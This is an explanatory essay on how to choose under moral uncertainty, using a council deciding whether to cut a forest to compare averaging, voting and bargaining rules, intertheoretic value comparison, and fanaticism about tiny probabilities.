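Rules that consider only which option is probably better can also lead an agent in a circle. In another example from MacAskill and colleagues, a manager named Jason has three applicants for a job. He has 30% credence in a view that ranks them A, B, C, 30% in one that ranks them B, C, A, and 40% in one that ranks them C, A, B. He is therefore 70% sure that A is better than B, 60% sure that B is better than C, and 70% sure that C is better than A. If he applies My Favourite Option to two applicants at a time, he will exchange B for A, A for C and C for B, and can lose a little at each step, like any agent with intransitive preferences. MacAskill and colleagues admit that their own account can also give cyclic results across different sets of options. They say that whether this does any harm depends on whether an agent should look ahead and choose the best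 sequence.

Gustafsson gave up My Favourite Theory because of a different problem, which arises when an agent expects to learn something before it chooses. His objection can be adapted to the forest. Suppose the council has a credence of 0.5 in each candidate and is about to read a new philosophical argument that will raise its credence in one of them to 0.51. The council thinks the argument is equally likely to favour either candidate. Under My Favourite Theory, the council will cut everything if the argument favours human use and leave the forest if it favours the ecosystem.

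If the human-use candidate is correct, there is a 0.51 chance that the argument will favour it. The plan's expected value on that candidate is therefore 0.51 × 10 + 0.49 × 0 = 5.1, and the same calculation gives 5.1 on the ecosystem candidate. Cutting part of the forest, whichever candidate the argument favours, is worth 6 on the first candidate and 7 on the second. The council can therefore see in advance that its plan has a lower expected value than partial cutting on both candidates. My Favourite Option and the Borda rule lead to the same bad plan. This reasoning never compares a point on one candidate with a point on the other, so a supporter of My Favourite Theory cannot dismiss it as he dismissed the complaint about stakes.

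Gustafsson's example has only two options at each choice, and it also defeats methods that rescale the theories to fit the options at hand. He thinks any rule without an exchange rate between theories will have problems. If two theories disagree about two options, and the agent cannot say under which theory more is at stake, she can only follow the slightly more credible one. Two such choices are enough to produce the bad plan. She could avoid it by committing to a plan beforehand, but then she would be ignoring new moral evidence. Gustafsson also sees no reason to give special authority to the moment when she made the plan.

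Averaging avoids the problem as long as the agent keeps the same exchange rate, because a plan that scores lower than another on every candidate also scores lower on any average with positive weights. Gustafsson concludes that maximising expected moral value might be the best rule available even if the exchange rate is arbitrary.

### Harsanyi's theorem

A theorem about groups of people supports a similar conclusion. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi studied how the preferences of a society should depend on those of its members. Stefan Riedener and others have applied his reasoning to moral theories, with candidate value functions in place of people. It needs three assumptions:

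- Each candidate's ranking of options and gambles satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.
- The agent's overall ranking satisfies them too.
- Options that are equally good on every candidate are equally good overall, and an option that is at least as good on every candidate and better on some is better overall.

It follows that overall value is a weighted sum of the candidates' utilities, apart from an arbitrary constant:

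V(A) = w₁ × U₁(A) + w₂ × U₂(A) + …, where every weight is positive.

When there are two candidates, the third assumption means that an option's overall value depends only on its pair of scores, such as (6, 7) for cutting part of the forest. The other two assumptions mean that a gamble's scores and its overall value are both averages over its possible results, so the overall value must be a weighted sum of the two scores. An even gamble between cutting everything (10, 0) and leaving the forest (0, 10) has scores of (5, 5), so cutting part must be better than that gamble whatever the weights are.

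The council's choice still depends on the weights. Cutting part is best only if w₁/w₂ is between 0.5 and 1.75. With credences of 0.51 and 0.49 and equal units, the ratio is 1.04. But if a point on the human-use candidate is worth two points on the ecosystem candidate, the ratio is 2.08 and the council should cut everything. The theorem doesn't determine which way of comparing the units is right.

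Harsanyi reached utilitarianism by adding a requirement of impartiality between people. This requirement has no obvious equivalent for moral theories, since they are not equally credible and ignoring a theory does it no injustice. Gustafsson therefore thinks the theorem leaves averaging as arbitrary as before. He also reports an objection from MacAskill and others that the agent has to supply an overall ranking of options before the theorem can yield any weights, even though that ranking is what the agent wanted to find.

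### Bargaining and moral parliaments

Bargaining rules are meant to work without an exchange rate. In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates negotiate and then vote. Under simple majority rule, the council's 51 human-use delegates could ignore the other 49. Bostrom therefore proposed that the delegates negotiate as if a lottery would decide the result, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. If the talks failed, the human-use side could expect 5.1 and the ecosystem side 4.9. Cutting part of the forest would give them 6 and 7, so both sides should vote for it.

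Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt have studied rules of this kind using the economic theory of bargaining. A standard solution, due to John Nash, is to calculate each side's gain over what it would get without a deal and choose the option with the highest product of gains. Multiplying all of one side's scores by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the choice stays the same. But the choice depends heavily on what happens without a deal. If the forest stays standing until the delegates agree, the ecosystem side already has 10 and no reason to accept 7.

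Another approach is to divide the agent's resources. The Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* describes a donor, J, who is unsure between two moral theories that differ only in which charity she should support. On one proposal, she gives 60% of her donations to global health, because she has 60% credence in the theory that favours it, and 40% to the other theory's cause. Averaging would usually send all the money to one charity, because if every dollar does as much good as the last, the charity with the higher expected choiceworthiness for the first dollar also has it for the rest. Dividing the money looks fairer, but many choices, such as whether to pass a law, don't involve a resource that can be divided.

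### Theories that only rank, and preferences with gaps

Some moral theories rank options without measuring how much better one is than another. On Kant's view, murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it may make no sense to ask which gap is larger. An agent cannot include such a theory in an average, so MacAskill and colleagues use the Borda rule when every theory the agent considers only ranks options.

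One argument for the Borda rule uses the case of Julia, a judge who is very confident that a defendant is innocent. If she acquits him, a crowd will riot and several people will die. She could also convict him or order a retrial. She has 35% credence in a view that ranks conviction first, then a retrial, then acquittal. Another view (34%) ranks a retrial first, then acquittal, then conviction, and a third (31%) ranks acquittal first, then a retrial, then conviction. My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option both select conviction, although a retrial is first or second on every view. The Borda rule selects a retrial, which scores 1.34, compared with 0.96 for acquittal and 0.70 for conviction.

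Voting theorists often prefer Condorcet methods, which elect any option that beats each of the others in a two-way contest. These methods would also select the retrial. MacAskill and colleagues reject them because becoming more confident in a theory can make the result worse by that theory's standards. In their example, a military commander's credence in one theory rises from 1/16 to 1/4, and a Condorcet method then switches to an option that the theory ranks lower than the previous choice.

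Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* relies on a weaker principle, stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of choiceworthiness and more likely to reach some level. A ticket that pays $2 if a coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads, even though the $1 ticket does better on heads. If a 10 means the same on both of the council's candidates, cutting everything dominates leaving the forest, because it has a 0.51 chance of scoring 10, compared with 0.49. But the principle cannot rank cutting everything against cutting part, because cutting everything is more likely to reach 10 and cutting part is more likely to reach 6.

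Tarsney applies the principle to someone who would prefer to watch a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house, and who believes that keeping a promise matters more than any pleasure. Helping dominates going to the game if the probability that the person made a binding promise is at least one half. A known difficulty with such thresholds is that risks can each fall below the threshold but together exceed it. For example, two independent 40% risks of breaking a promise give a 64% chance of breaking at least one. Tarsney offers a solution, which he admits is intuitively imperfect.

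An agent might also keep its candidates as a set instead of combining them. It then prefers one option to another only if every value function in the set agrees. Such an agent gives up Completeness, the axiom that any two options can be ranked. Robert Aumann showed in 1962 how much of utility theory still holds without it. A council that kept both of its candidates would have no preference among its three options, though it would still prefer cutting part to the even gamble. It could decide by narrowing the set. If it were sure only that the ratio of the weights lay between 0.8 and 1.5, cutting part would be best on every remaining weighting.

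The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that incomplete preferences typically violate a condition called expansion consistency. The condition requires that if two options are both permissible in one set, then in any larger set that contains it they are either both permissible or both impermissible. Suppose the council may either cut part of the forest (6, 7) or leave it alone (0, 10), and then discovers a better way of cutting part, which scores (6.5, 7.5). The old way of cutting is no longer permissible, but leaving the forest alone still is. This seems reasonable, so the condition may be too strong.

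Sequences of choices are more worrying. The council could switch from cutting part of the forest to leaving it uncut, and then to a badly run version of cutting part that scores (5, 6). Neither switch goes against its preferences, but together they leave it worse off on both candidates. To prevent this, it could refuse any option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Its permitted choices would then depend on its past, much as they do for an agent that sticks to an earlier plan.

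### Doubt about the rule itself

The council may also be unsure which rule is correct. If it can't decide between averaging and My Favourite Theory, it seems to need another rule to combine their verdicts, and it may be unsure about that rule too. Weatherson thinks this regress is fatal to the search for rational principles about moral doubt. If an agent has to take account of its uncertainty at every level, it never reaches a decision. If it may stop at some level, an externalist will ask why it could not have stopped at the start.

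Sepielli replies that accounting for more of one's uncertainty may be more rational than accounting for less, even if nobody can account for all of it. Philip Trammell proved that, under fairly strong assumptions, the rules' rankings of the options converge as the agent moves up the levels. As a simplified example, suppose two rules give an option scores of 4 and 8, and two second-level rules each average these scores, one giving three-quarters of the weight to the first and the other giving three-quarters to the second. The results are 5 and 7, and repeating the step gives 5.5 and 6.5. The gap keeps halving, so the agent can become confident about the option without deciding between the rules.

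The gap closes in this example because every higher rule gives some weight to both verdicts below it and the verdicts are on a common scale. A rule that follows only the most credible verdict might not close the gap. But the regress also arises outside morality. Someone who doubts whether expected utility is the right theory for ordinary gambles faces the same series of questions, yet few people conclude that there is no rational way to decide whether to buy insurance.

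### Rules in machine ethics

Researchers in machine ethics have built several of these rules into software. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) start from expected choiceworthiness, but they think an agent's credences should depend on its circumstances. In their example, a small robot in a burning hospital can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin. The country is under blockade, so the insulin may save many lives, but the robot has too little time and computing power to predict this well. They therefore reduce the robot's credence in utilitarianism when it evaluates saving the insulin, but not when it evaluates saving the patient.

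Szabo and Modgil show that letting credences vary between options can violate the weak Pareto principle, which requires an agent to prefer an option that is better on every theory. Suppose one option scores 10 and 2 on two theories and another scores 9 and 1. If the agent's credences in the theories are 0.1 and 0.9 when it assesses the first option, but 0.5 each when it assesses the second, the weighted averages are 2.8 and 5, so the agent picks the worse option. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a hospital has better survival rates than its rival for both mild and severe cases but a worse rate overall, because a larger share of its patients are severe cases. They don't think the violation is necessarily a fault. But the robot's problem is that its forecast is poor, so its doubt is about facts. It could allow for this in the probabilities it uses to calculate the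 utilitarian scores, and keep one set of credences for both actions.

Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman designed a learning agent that gives each moral theory a limited budget of votes to spend over a series of decisions. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, by Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025), the people responsible for a system rank its moral theories by priority, with ties allowed, instead of assigning them votes or credences. The software then plans the sequence of actions least likely to lead to a regrettable outcome. An outcome is regrettable if it violates a theory and, given what the agent knew when it chose, another action would have been less likely to violate that theory. A company therefore has nothing to regret if it tries to develop a life-saving drug and fails, but it does if it makes a beauty product instead.

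Kolker and colleagues test the method on the case of Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. If he waits, he has a 60% chance of dying in each of the next two hours, so his chance of surviving both is 16%. If he steals it, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies and a 10% chance that both die. If each death counts as −10, stealing has an expected utility of −5 and waiting both hours has an expected utility of −8.4, so a utilitarian would favour stealing, while a strict duty not to steal forbids it. Ranking the theories avoids putting the duty and the deaths on one scale. But a theory ranked strictly above another takes priority however much is at stake according to the lower one, which is also the main complaint about My Favourite Theory.

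## Putting rival value functions on one scale

The council's average depends on the units used for its two candidate value functions, and the functions themselves don't determine those units. Suppose the council has equal credence in both, and a clerk multiplies every human-use score by four. The human-use candidate's preferences stay the same, but the averages change.

| Option | Human-use candidate × 4 | Ecosystem candidate | New average | Original average |
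|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut all | 40 | 0 | 20 | 5 |
| Cut part | 24 | 7 | 15.5 | 6.5 |
| Leave | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The council should now cut everything, although nobody has learned anything about the forest or ethics. Both results are consistent with Harsanyi's theorem, which allows any positive weights. Philosophers call the lack of a common unit the problem of intertheoretic comparison.

### Expected expected utility

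The steward who manages the forest for an absent owner has the same difficulty. Boutilier (2003), in *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, studied it for software agents that make decisions on behalf of users. Such an agent may have a probability distribution over utility functions, any of which could be the user's. It works out an option's expected utility on each function and then averages the results, which gives the option's "expected expected utility":

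EEU(A) = Pr(U₁) × EU₁(A) + Pr(U₂) × EU₂(A) + …

Boutilier points out that decisions made this way depend on how the agent represents each utility function, and he uses the axioms of decision theory to examine when they are sensible. He also considers what this means for preference elicitation, in which software asks users questions to narrow down what they want.

The owner's preferences between gambles fix the utilities within each function. The steward can compare utilities across the two functions if he also has preferences of his own about combinations of an outcome and an owner, such as "the forest stands and she loves trees", and all of these preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. They then yield a single utility function over the combinations, and the average no longer depends on which numbers were used to write each function. For example, if he thinks the two kinds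 of owner are equally likely and is indifferent between cutting everything and leaving the forest, he is treating the gap between best and worst as equally large on both functions. Asking the owner about more gambles can't replace the steward's preferences, because she can't say how her satisfaction compares with that of the person she might have turned out to be.

### Common ground

The council could look for something that both candidates value, such as the benefits people get from the forest. Suppose a regional fund offers the village a grant that would benefit people exactly as much as felling the whole forest, but with no trees cut. The human-use candidate scores this gain at 10. If the ecosystem candidate values human benefits in the same way, the gain is equally large there, and the council can compare it with the difference between cutting everything and leaving the forest on the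 ecosystem candidate's scale. If the gain equals that difference, the original table has the right units. If the gain is four times as large, the council should multiply the human-use scores by four and cut everything.

This method works best when two views differ on a single question, as Susan's do about chimpanzees. Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli hoped to apply it more widely. In Sepielli's version, if two theories agree about the ratio between two differences in value, they also agree about the size of those differences.

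MacAskill and colleagues show that this leads to a contradiction. In their example, a drug would give Annie and Betty nine more years of life each. A utilitarian adds up years of life, while a prioritarian adds up the square roots of people's lifetimes. Both think saving the two women is twice as good as saving one. If the women are 16, saving one is worth 25 − 16 = 9 to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian units. But if they are 64, saving one is still worth 9 to the utilitarian and only √73 − √64, or about 0.54, to the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals about 16.5 utilitarian units. Sepielli has since given up this version.

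Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, makes a more modest proposal, which applies only within classes of theories that share strong enough principles. If beauty has value on two such theories, an agent should normally assume that the reasons to promote it are equally strong on both. MacAskill and colleagues test this with three theories. On the first, a unit of pleasure is worth a unit of knowledge; on the second, a unit of knowledge is worth a unit of beauty; and on the third, a unit of beauty is worth two units of pleasure. If each good has the same value on every theory that includes it, a unit of pleasure is worth two units of pleasure, which is impossible.

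Tarsney replies that an agent with these beliefs is irrational unless it has some explanation of why a good changes its value from one theory to another. MacAskill and colleagues think this assumes what is in dispute, because a sceptic denies that the agent needs any belief about how theories compare. Their objection is fair if Tarsney's argument is meant as a reply to the sceptic, but a council that already believes its candidate theories agree about human welfare can still use that belief to find a unit. The method helps much less with a pair such as Kantianism and utilitarianism, which may share no category of reasons.

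### A universal scale

MacAskill and colleagues hold that degrees of choiceworthiness are real quantities, like mass, and that every theory places options on the same scale.

Their main argument starts with a woman who thinks the welfare of her family and friends matters more than that of strangers, then comes to believe that everyone's welfare matters equally. She could lower the value she gives her family and friends to that of strangers, or raise the value she gives strangers to that of her family and friends. Both changes lead to the same ranking of options and gambles, but more is at stake after the second. Disappointment would be fitting after the first change, and a new sense of connection with strangers after the second. If the two changes result in different moral views, a moral theory contains more than a ranking.

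The comparison with mass explains what the extra content might be. Someone who thinks mass is an intrinsic property of objects can make sense of a universe in which everything is twice as massive, even though the ratios between masses are unchanged, while someone who thinks only the relations between objects are fundamental cannot. MacAskill and colleagues take the intrinsic view of choiceworthiness. They admit that it requires abstract properties, but think accepting these is a small further step for anyone who already believes in moral facts.

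On this account, "the human-use candidate" is a family of theories, one for each size of unit, and the council has to divide its credence among them. Suppose it thinks it equally likely that the original table is right and that human-use points are worth four times as much. If it keeps the ecosystem scores fixed, it multiplies the human-use scores by 2.5 on average. The averages for cutting all, cutting part and leaving are then 12.5, 11 and 5, so it should cut everything. If it instead keeps the human-use scores fixed, it multiplies the ecosystem scores by either 1 or 1/4, which is 0.625 on average. The averages are then about 5, 5.2 and 3.1, so it should cut part. The council therefore needs to know which candidate's unit is uncertain in size, as well as how the sizes of the two units might be related.

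MacAskill and colleagues would settle such questions with the usual methods of ethics, such as intuitions about cases. These methods might rule out a version of prioritarianism under which a year of healthy life in a rich country is worth a million times what it is under utilitarianism, but the council seems unlikely to learn from them whether the right multiple is one or four.

Ross has another version of the universal scale, in which facts about what it is rational to do determine how theories compare. If someone has a 10% credence in a theory that favours A and a 90% credence in one that favours B, and she ought to choose A, the difference between the options must be at least nine times as large on the first theory. MacAskill and colleagues object that this gets the explanation backwards. Someone with a 20% credence in Singer's view of poverty ought to give because so much is at stake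 if he is right. The objection is weaker for the steward, who is trying to serve the owner consistently and can let his own preferences set the unit.

### Equal range and equal variance

There may be no fact that connects the two candidates' units, but the council must still decide, and it could try to be fair to both. Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best available option as equally good on every theory and the worst as equally bad. The original forest table already does this, because both candidates' scores run from 0 to 10. Lockhart compared his rule to giving each voter one vote, however strongly they feel.

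Sepielli objects that the rule is arbitrary, since an agent could just as well equalise the gap between the best option and the average one. MacAskill and colleagues accept Lockhart's aim of giving theories "equal say" but argue that his rule does not achieve it. Suppose Sophie has a 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism on which value has an upper limit, reached when 10 billion lives are saved, and a lower limit, reached when 10 billion people are forced to live in agony. She has a 1% credence in a strict theory that sorts every act into right and absolutely wrong. A murderer is at her door, and she could save her family by lying. If the theories have equal ranges over all conceivable options, lying is as bad on the strict theory as the agony of 10 billion people is on the utilitarian one. Her 1% credence in the strict theory is then enough to require her to tell the truth, which MacAskill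 and colleagues find incredible.

One proposal is to equalise the theories' variance, which is the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean. The agent divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance, so that every theory has a variance of one.

The two rules can disagree in a simple case with five options. Candidate X, with a credence of 0.47, gives a score of 1 to A and 0 to everything else. Candidate Y, with a credence of 0.53, gives 1 to B and C and 0 to the rest. The two candidates have equal ranges, but X has a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.16, while Y has a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.24. The standard deviations are 0.4 and about 0.49, and dividing by them turns a score of 1 into 2.5 on X and about 2.04 on Y.

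| Option | X | Y | Average with equal range | Average with equal variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.47 | 1.18 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.53 | 1.08 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.53 | 1.08 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B and C tie for best under equal range, while A is best under equal variance. X's scores are less spread out, so equal variance multiplies them by a larger factor, which favours X here.

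MacAskill and colleagues give two arguments that equal variance is the right way to give theories equal say, both based on results by Owen Cotton-Barratt. In one, a theory's scores are the coordinates of a point, with one coordinate for each option. Theories that give every option the same score never affect a choice, and they all lie on a straight line. A theory's distance from that line is proportional to its standard deviation, so theories with equal variance are equally far from the theories that have no influence.

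The other argument adapts the idea of voting power. Here, a theory's voting power is how much better the agent's decision would become, by that theory's own standards, if the agent's credence in it rose slightly. If the agent starts out with no idea of its credences, only equal variance makes this gain the same for every theory.

### Dependence on the set of options

Under equal variance, removing options that nobody would choose can change which option is best. If D and E are removed from the five-option case, X gives 1 to one option out of three and Y gives 1 to two out of three. Their variances are now equal, so B wins by 0.53 to 0.47 before rescaling. This violates contraction consistency, which requires that an option permissible in one set remain permissible in any subset containing it.

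Equal range has a similar problem. Suppose the council with the original forest table could also replace the forest with an open-pit mine, which scores 5 on the human-use candidate and −90 on the ecosystem candidate. Both candidates rank the mine below cutting part. The ecosystem scores now have a range of 100, so the council must divide them by ten to match the human-use range. At equal credence, cutting everything then averages 5 and cutting part averages 3.35. Adding the mine has changed the council's choice to cutting everything, even though the council would never choose the mine itself. Equal variance gives the same result. Tarsney's *Vive la Différence?* gives a similar example, in which several theories lose almost all their influence over the choice among reasonable options because they rate one obviously terrible option even lower than the other theories do.

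Splitting an option can also change the result. If there are two equally good ways of doing A, X and Y each give 1 to two of the six options, so their variances are equal again and B wins. MacAskill and colleagues solve this as they do for the Borda rule, by giving each option a size, or measure, that is divided when the option is split.

But the agent then has to choose the sizes. Suppose B and C are two ways of doing the same thing, so A, D and E each have size 1/4 and B and C each have size 1/8. X and Y now have equal variances and B wins, although the scores and credences are the same as in the table. Tarsney thinks it would be extremely difficult to define a measure over all options in a principled way without implausible practical results.

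An agent could rescale each theory over all conceivable options, so that the result would not depend on which options happen to be available. But nobody could carry out that calculation, and Tarsney adds that some theories might have no well-defined variance over so large a set. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer to use the available options and accept the violations of contraction consistency. They point out that one common reason for requiring contraction consistency in elections is to discourage voters from misreporting their preferences, which does not apply to theories.

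Both rules also ignore the content of the theories. Suppose two forms of utilitarianism agree about humans, but only one counts other animals, and it values an animal's life at half a human's. The natural comparison gives a human life the same value on both. Suppose the options are an empty world, a world with 100 humans, and a world with 100 humans and 800 animals. These are worth 0, 100 and 100 on the humans-only theory, and 0, 100 and 500 on the broader one. Equal range divides the broader theory's values by five, so a human life is worth only a fifth as much on it as on the humans-only theory. MacAskill and colleagues therefore reject equal variance as an account of how theories really compare, and use it only when no true comparison exists.

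### Measuring desire instead of choiceworthiness

In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Nicholas Makins argues that the difficulty comes from taking the scores from the theories. He would have the agent ask how much it would desire an option, supposing that a given theory were true:

ED(A) = d(A | T₁) × Cr(T₁) + d(A | T₂) × Cr(T₂) + …

Here d(A | T₁) is how strongly the agent desires A, supposing that T₁ is true. All the numbers measure the strength of one agent's desires, so they are already on one scale. The council would ask how much it would want the forest to stand if the ecosystem candidate were correct, and how much it would want the timber if the human-use candidate were correct.

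The method also applies to theories that assign no scores. Suppose someone is deciding whether to tell a friend the painful truth about his singing, and she has some credence in a commandment against lying. The commandment gives no measure of how bad a lie is, but she can imagine that it is binding and consider how much she would then want to avoid lying, given everything else she cares about.

Richard Bradley has argued that comparisons of this kind are confused, because a supposition is a standpoint from which the agent evaluates things, not part of what the agent evaluates. Makins replies that we easily compare beliefs across suppositions. For example, we can ask whether rain in London, given rain in Leeds, is more likely than tuberculosis, given a positive skin test. This makes it plausible that comparisons of desire are meaningful too, though probabilities have a fixed scale from 0 to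 1 and desires do not. Makins assumes that the strength of a desire is a real psychological quantity, which an economist who thinks utilities only summarise choices would not accept.

The proposal suits an agent that wants to act consistently on its own concerns. Makins intends it as an account of instrumental rationality, which does not require the agent to care about morality to any particular degree. A council member who would hardly care about the forest even if its flourishing were good in itself can score it close to zero without being irrational. But the council wanted to know how much weight the ecosystem candidate deserves, and its present desires may not reflect that. MacAskill and colleagues object similarly to measuring wrongness by how strongly people are disposed to blame. A bleak theory might depress a person so much that all her dispositions weakened, but that would not mean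 less was at stake according to the theory.

### Theories that have no numerical scale

Rescaling works only if each theory assigns numbers that can be rescaled. Tarsney argues that theories differ in structure much more than earlier writers recognised. An extreme libertarian theory might only divide acts into those that violate someone's rights and those that don't. Other theories rank options without measuring the gaps, allow infinite values, or score options on several dimensions at once. Ordinary moral thinking probably mixes these structures, since it measures some benefits precisely but treats a ban on punishing the innocent quite differently.

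An agent could assign numbers to theories that only rank options. MacAskill and colleagues give these theories Borda scores, then equalise the variance of those scores with that of the other theories. Tarsney objects that this invents information and can have strange effects. In his example, someone has a million options and ten theories that only rank them. All ten agree on which hundred options are good. Nine also rank the bad options in detail, but the tenth treats all the bad options as equal. Its Borda scores therefore vary less, and rescaling magnifies them. If the options are weighted equally and the theories have equal credence, a one-place difference among the good options counts about 58 times as much on the tenth theory as on any of the others.

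The agent could instead discard the numbers and use only what all theories have in common, such as which options they permit. Tarsney shows how much value this can lose, using three equally probable theories and three separate choices. In each choice, the safe option is worth 1 on two of the theories and 0 on the third, while the bold option is worth 10 on the third theory and 0 on the other two. The theory on which the bold option is better changes each time. An agent that ignores the sizes of these differences always picks the safe option, because it is better on two of the three theories, and gets a total of 2 on each theory. The bold options would have given it 10 on each theory, which is better however the theories' units are related.

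Tarsney tentatively prefers to combine theories in stages. The agent first averages the values assigned by theories that share a scale, then uses a voting rule to combine the result with the theories that don't assign numerical values. He illustrates this with Betty, who can save five people in an alley only by destroying a truck whose brakes have failed. This would kill the innocent driver and destroy the priceless art on board.

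| Theory | Betty's credence | Destroy the truck | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only pleasure matters | 0.30 | −30 | −100 |
| Pleasure and art both matter | 0.30 | −230 | −100 |
| A duty to destroy the truck | 0.25 | Permissible | Impermissible |
| A duty not to destroy it | 0.15 | Impermissible | Permissible |

If Betty used My Favourite Option, destroying the truck would win by 0.55 to 0.45. But the first two theories assign the same value to pleasure, so she can average them. Weighted by credence, destroying the truck scores −78 and doing nothing scores −60. Their combined credence of 0.6 therefore counts towards doing nothing, which wins by 0.75 to 0.25.

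MacAskill and colleagues reject this kind of procedure because losing confidence in a theory can make the result better by that theory's standards. Suppose an agent has a credence of 4/9 in a theory that only ranks A above B above C, 2/9 in a theory that scores them 20, 10 and 0, and 3/9 in a theory that scores them 0, 10 and 20. Together, the two scoring theories favour C and have a weight of 5/9, so C wins. If the agent then drops the theory that scores A at 20 and raises its other credences in proportion, the ranking theory has a weight of 4/7 and A wins.

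Tarsney has pointed out that the single-step method has the same fault when the agent is also unsure about the facts. Its proponents tentatively respond by averaging over facts and moral theories together. This restores consistency, but it treats even a theory that tells people to avoid the worst possible outcome, whatever its probability, as if it recommended maximising expected value.

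## Keeping tiny chances of enormous value from deciding everything

Suppose a council member thinks the forest might be sacred, so that cutting down any of it would be gravely wrong. The council gives this third candidate value function a credence of 0.001 and divides the rest equally between the other two. It believes that all three share a scale, on which the third assigns −100,000 to any cutting.

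| Option | Human-use candidate (0.4995) | Ecosystem candidate (0.4995) | Sacred-forest candidate (0.001) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut all | 10 | 0 | −100,000 | −95.0 |
| Cut part | 6 | 7 | −100,000 | −93.5 |
| Leave | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5.0 |

The council should now leave the forest alone, although it is 99.9% sure that the forest is not sacred. The other two candidates no longer affect the decision, because cutting can gain at most 10 points on either of them, while any cutting lowers the average by 100 points because of the sacred-forest candidate. Cutting part of the forest would have the highest average again only if the credence in the sacred-forest candidate fell below about 0.000015, or one in 67,000. Rescaling the candidates to equal ranges would also make partial cutting the best option again, but the council could justify that only if it had no true comparison between them.

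### Fanaticism

Philosophers use the word "fanaticism" for a general claim about such choices, which has a positive and a negative half:

- For any finite good and any probability above zero, some larger finite good exists such that getting it with that probability, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting the smaller good for certain.
- For any finite loss and any probability above zero, some larger finite loss exists such that suffering the smaller loss for certain is better than facing the larger one with that probability.

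Anyone who maximises expected value must accept the positive half if value has no upper limit. A chance p of an outcome worth V has an expected value of p × V, which exceeds a sure value of v whenever V is greater than v/p. If v is 10 and p is one in a million, V has to exceed 10 million. Without an upper limit, some outcome is always worth more than v/p, however small p is. The negative half follows in the same way if value has no lower limit.

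Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that, given the assumptions of Harsanyi's theorem, any credence in a single candidate with unlimited values is enough for fanaticism, even if the agent is confident in candidates whose values are limited. Whatever the exchange rate between the candidates, the theorem's weighted sum then has no limit either, except in odd cases where they cancel out. My Favourite Theory and externalism avoid this result, and Beckstead and Thomas accept that one could treat it as an objection to using expected utility for moral doubt.

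They also show that avoiding fanaticism has a drawback. Imagine a dying woman with a ticket for one more year of happy life. A devil offers to swap it for ten years with a probability of 0.999, then 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and reduces the chance of getting it by only 0.1%, so each looks worthwhile. After 50,000 trades, she has less than one chance in a billion trillion of getting any extra life.

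If she shouldn't end up there, either at least one trade in the series is bad or "better than" is not transitive. Both standard remedies for fanaticism are what Beckstead and Thomas call "timid", meaning that they sometimes let her refuse a slightly smaller chance of a larger prize, no matter how much larger the prize is.

### Ignoring small probabilities

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended versions of this idea. If the council ignores probabilities below 0.01, it ignores the possibility that the forest is sacred and cuts part of it. If the threshold is 0.0001 instead, the council has to leave the forest alone, and there is no obvious reason to prefer one threshold to the other.

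As with My Favourite Theory, the advice also depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities. A credence of 0.012 that the forest is sacred would pass the 0.01 threshold, but if the agent split that view into two versions with a credence of 0.006 each, neither would pass. The problem is worse for continuous quantities such as rainfall. Every exact amount of rainfall next year has a probability of zero, so a farmer who ignored every outcome below the threshold would have nothing left to consider.

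The rule can also permit dominated choices. Suppose two pesticides differ only in that one has a 0.1% chance of poisoning the village well. With a threshold of 1%, the rule implies that the council should be indifferent between them. The council could break ties in favour of the safer product, but if that product costs a penny more, there is no tie, and the rule implies that the council should buy the more dangerous one.

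Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, called tail discounting. The agent orders a gamble's outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small slice of probability at each end, except to break ties. This removes the dependence on how finely the agent divides outcomes, but a sharp threshold remains. A chance just below the threshold of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating one life. The agent must still accept long shots whose probability is slightly above the threshold.

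Kosonen (2022) argues that agents who ignore small probabilities are open to money pumps, in which they pay for a series of choices that leaves them worse off. This happens because they violate Independence, an axiom that *Money-Pump Arguments* defends on similar grounds. Suppose a village ignores probabilities below 1% and has a 25% chance of winning a grant, which it can take either as a small sure benefit or as a 2% chance of a vast one. If it wins, it will choose the chance of the vast benefit. Before it knows whether it has won, however, its chance of getting the vast benefit is only 0.5%, which it ignores. It will therefore pay to reserve the small benefit, then pay again to switch if it wins. A village that foresaw this would pay to give up its right to switch, although it could keep the small benefit for free by not switching.

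Small risks can also add up, as they did with the promises. An agent who ignores an independent 0.1% risk of disaster on 1,000 occasions has a 63% chance of at least one disaster. This objection to ignoring small risks applies less directly to the sacred-forest candidate, because it is either correct in every decision or in none. The chance that the council has done something terrible stays at 0.1% however many forests it cuts down.

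### Limiting utility

The other remedy is to put upper and lower limits on utility. This is plausible for the value of money to one person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it would be quite reasonable to take $1 million for certain over a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of a blank cheque for any finite amount. But saving a third person's life doesn't seem less important just because the agent has already saved two others.

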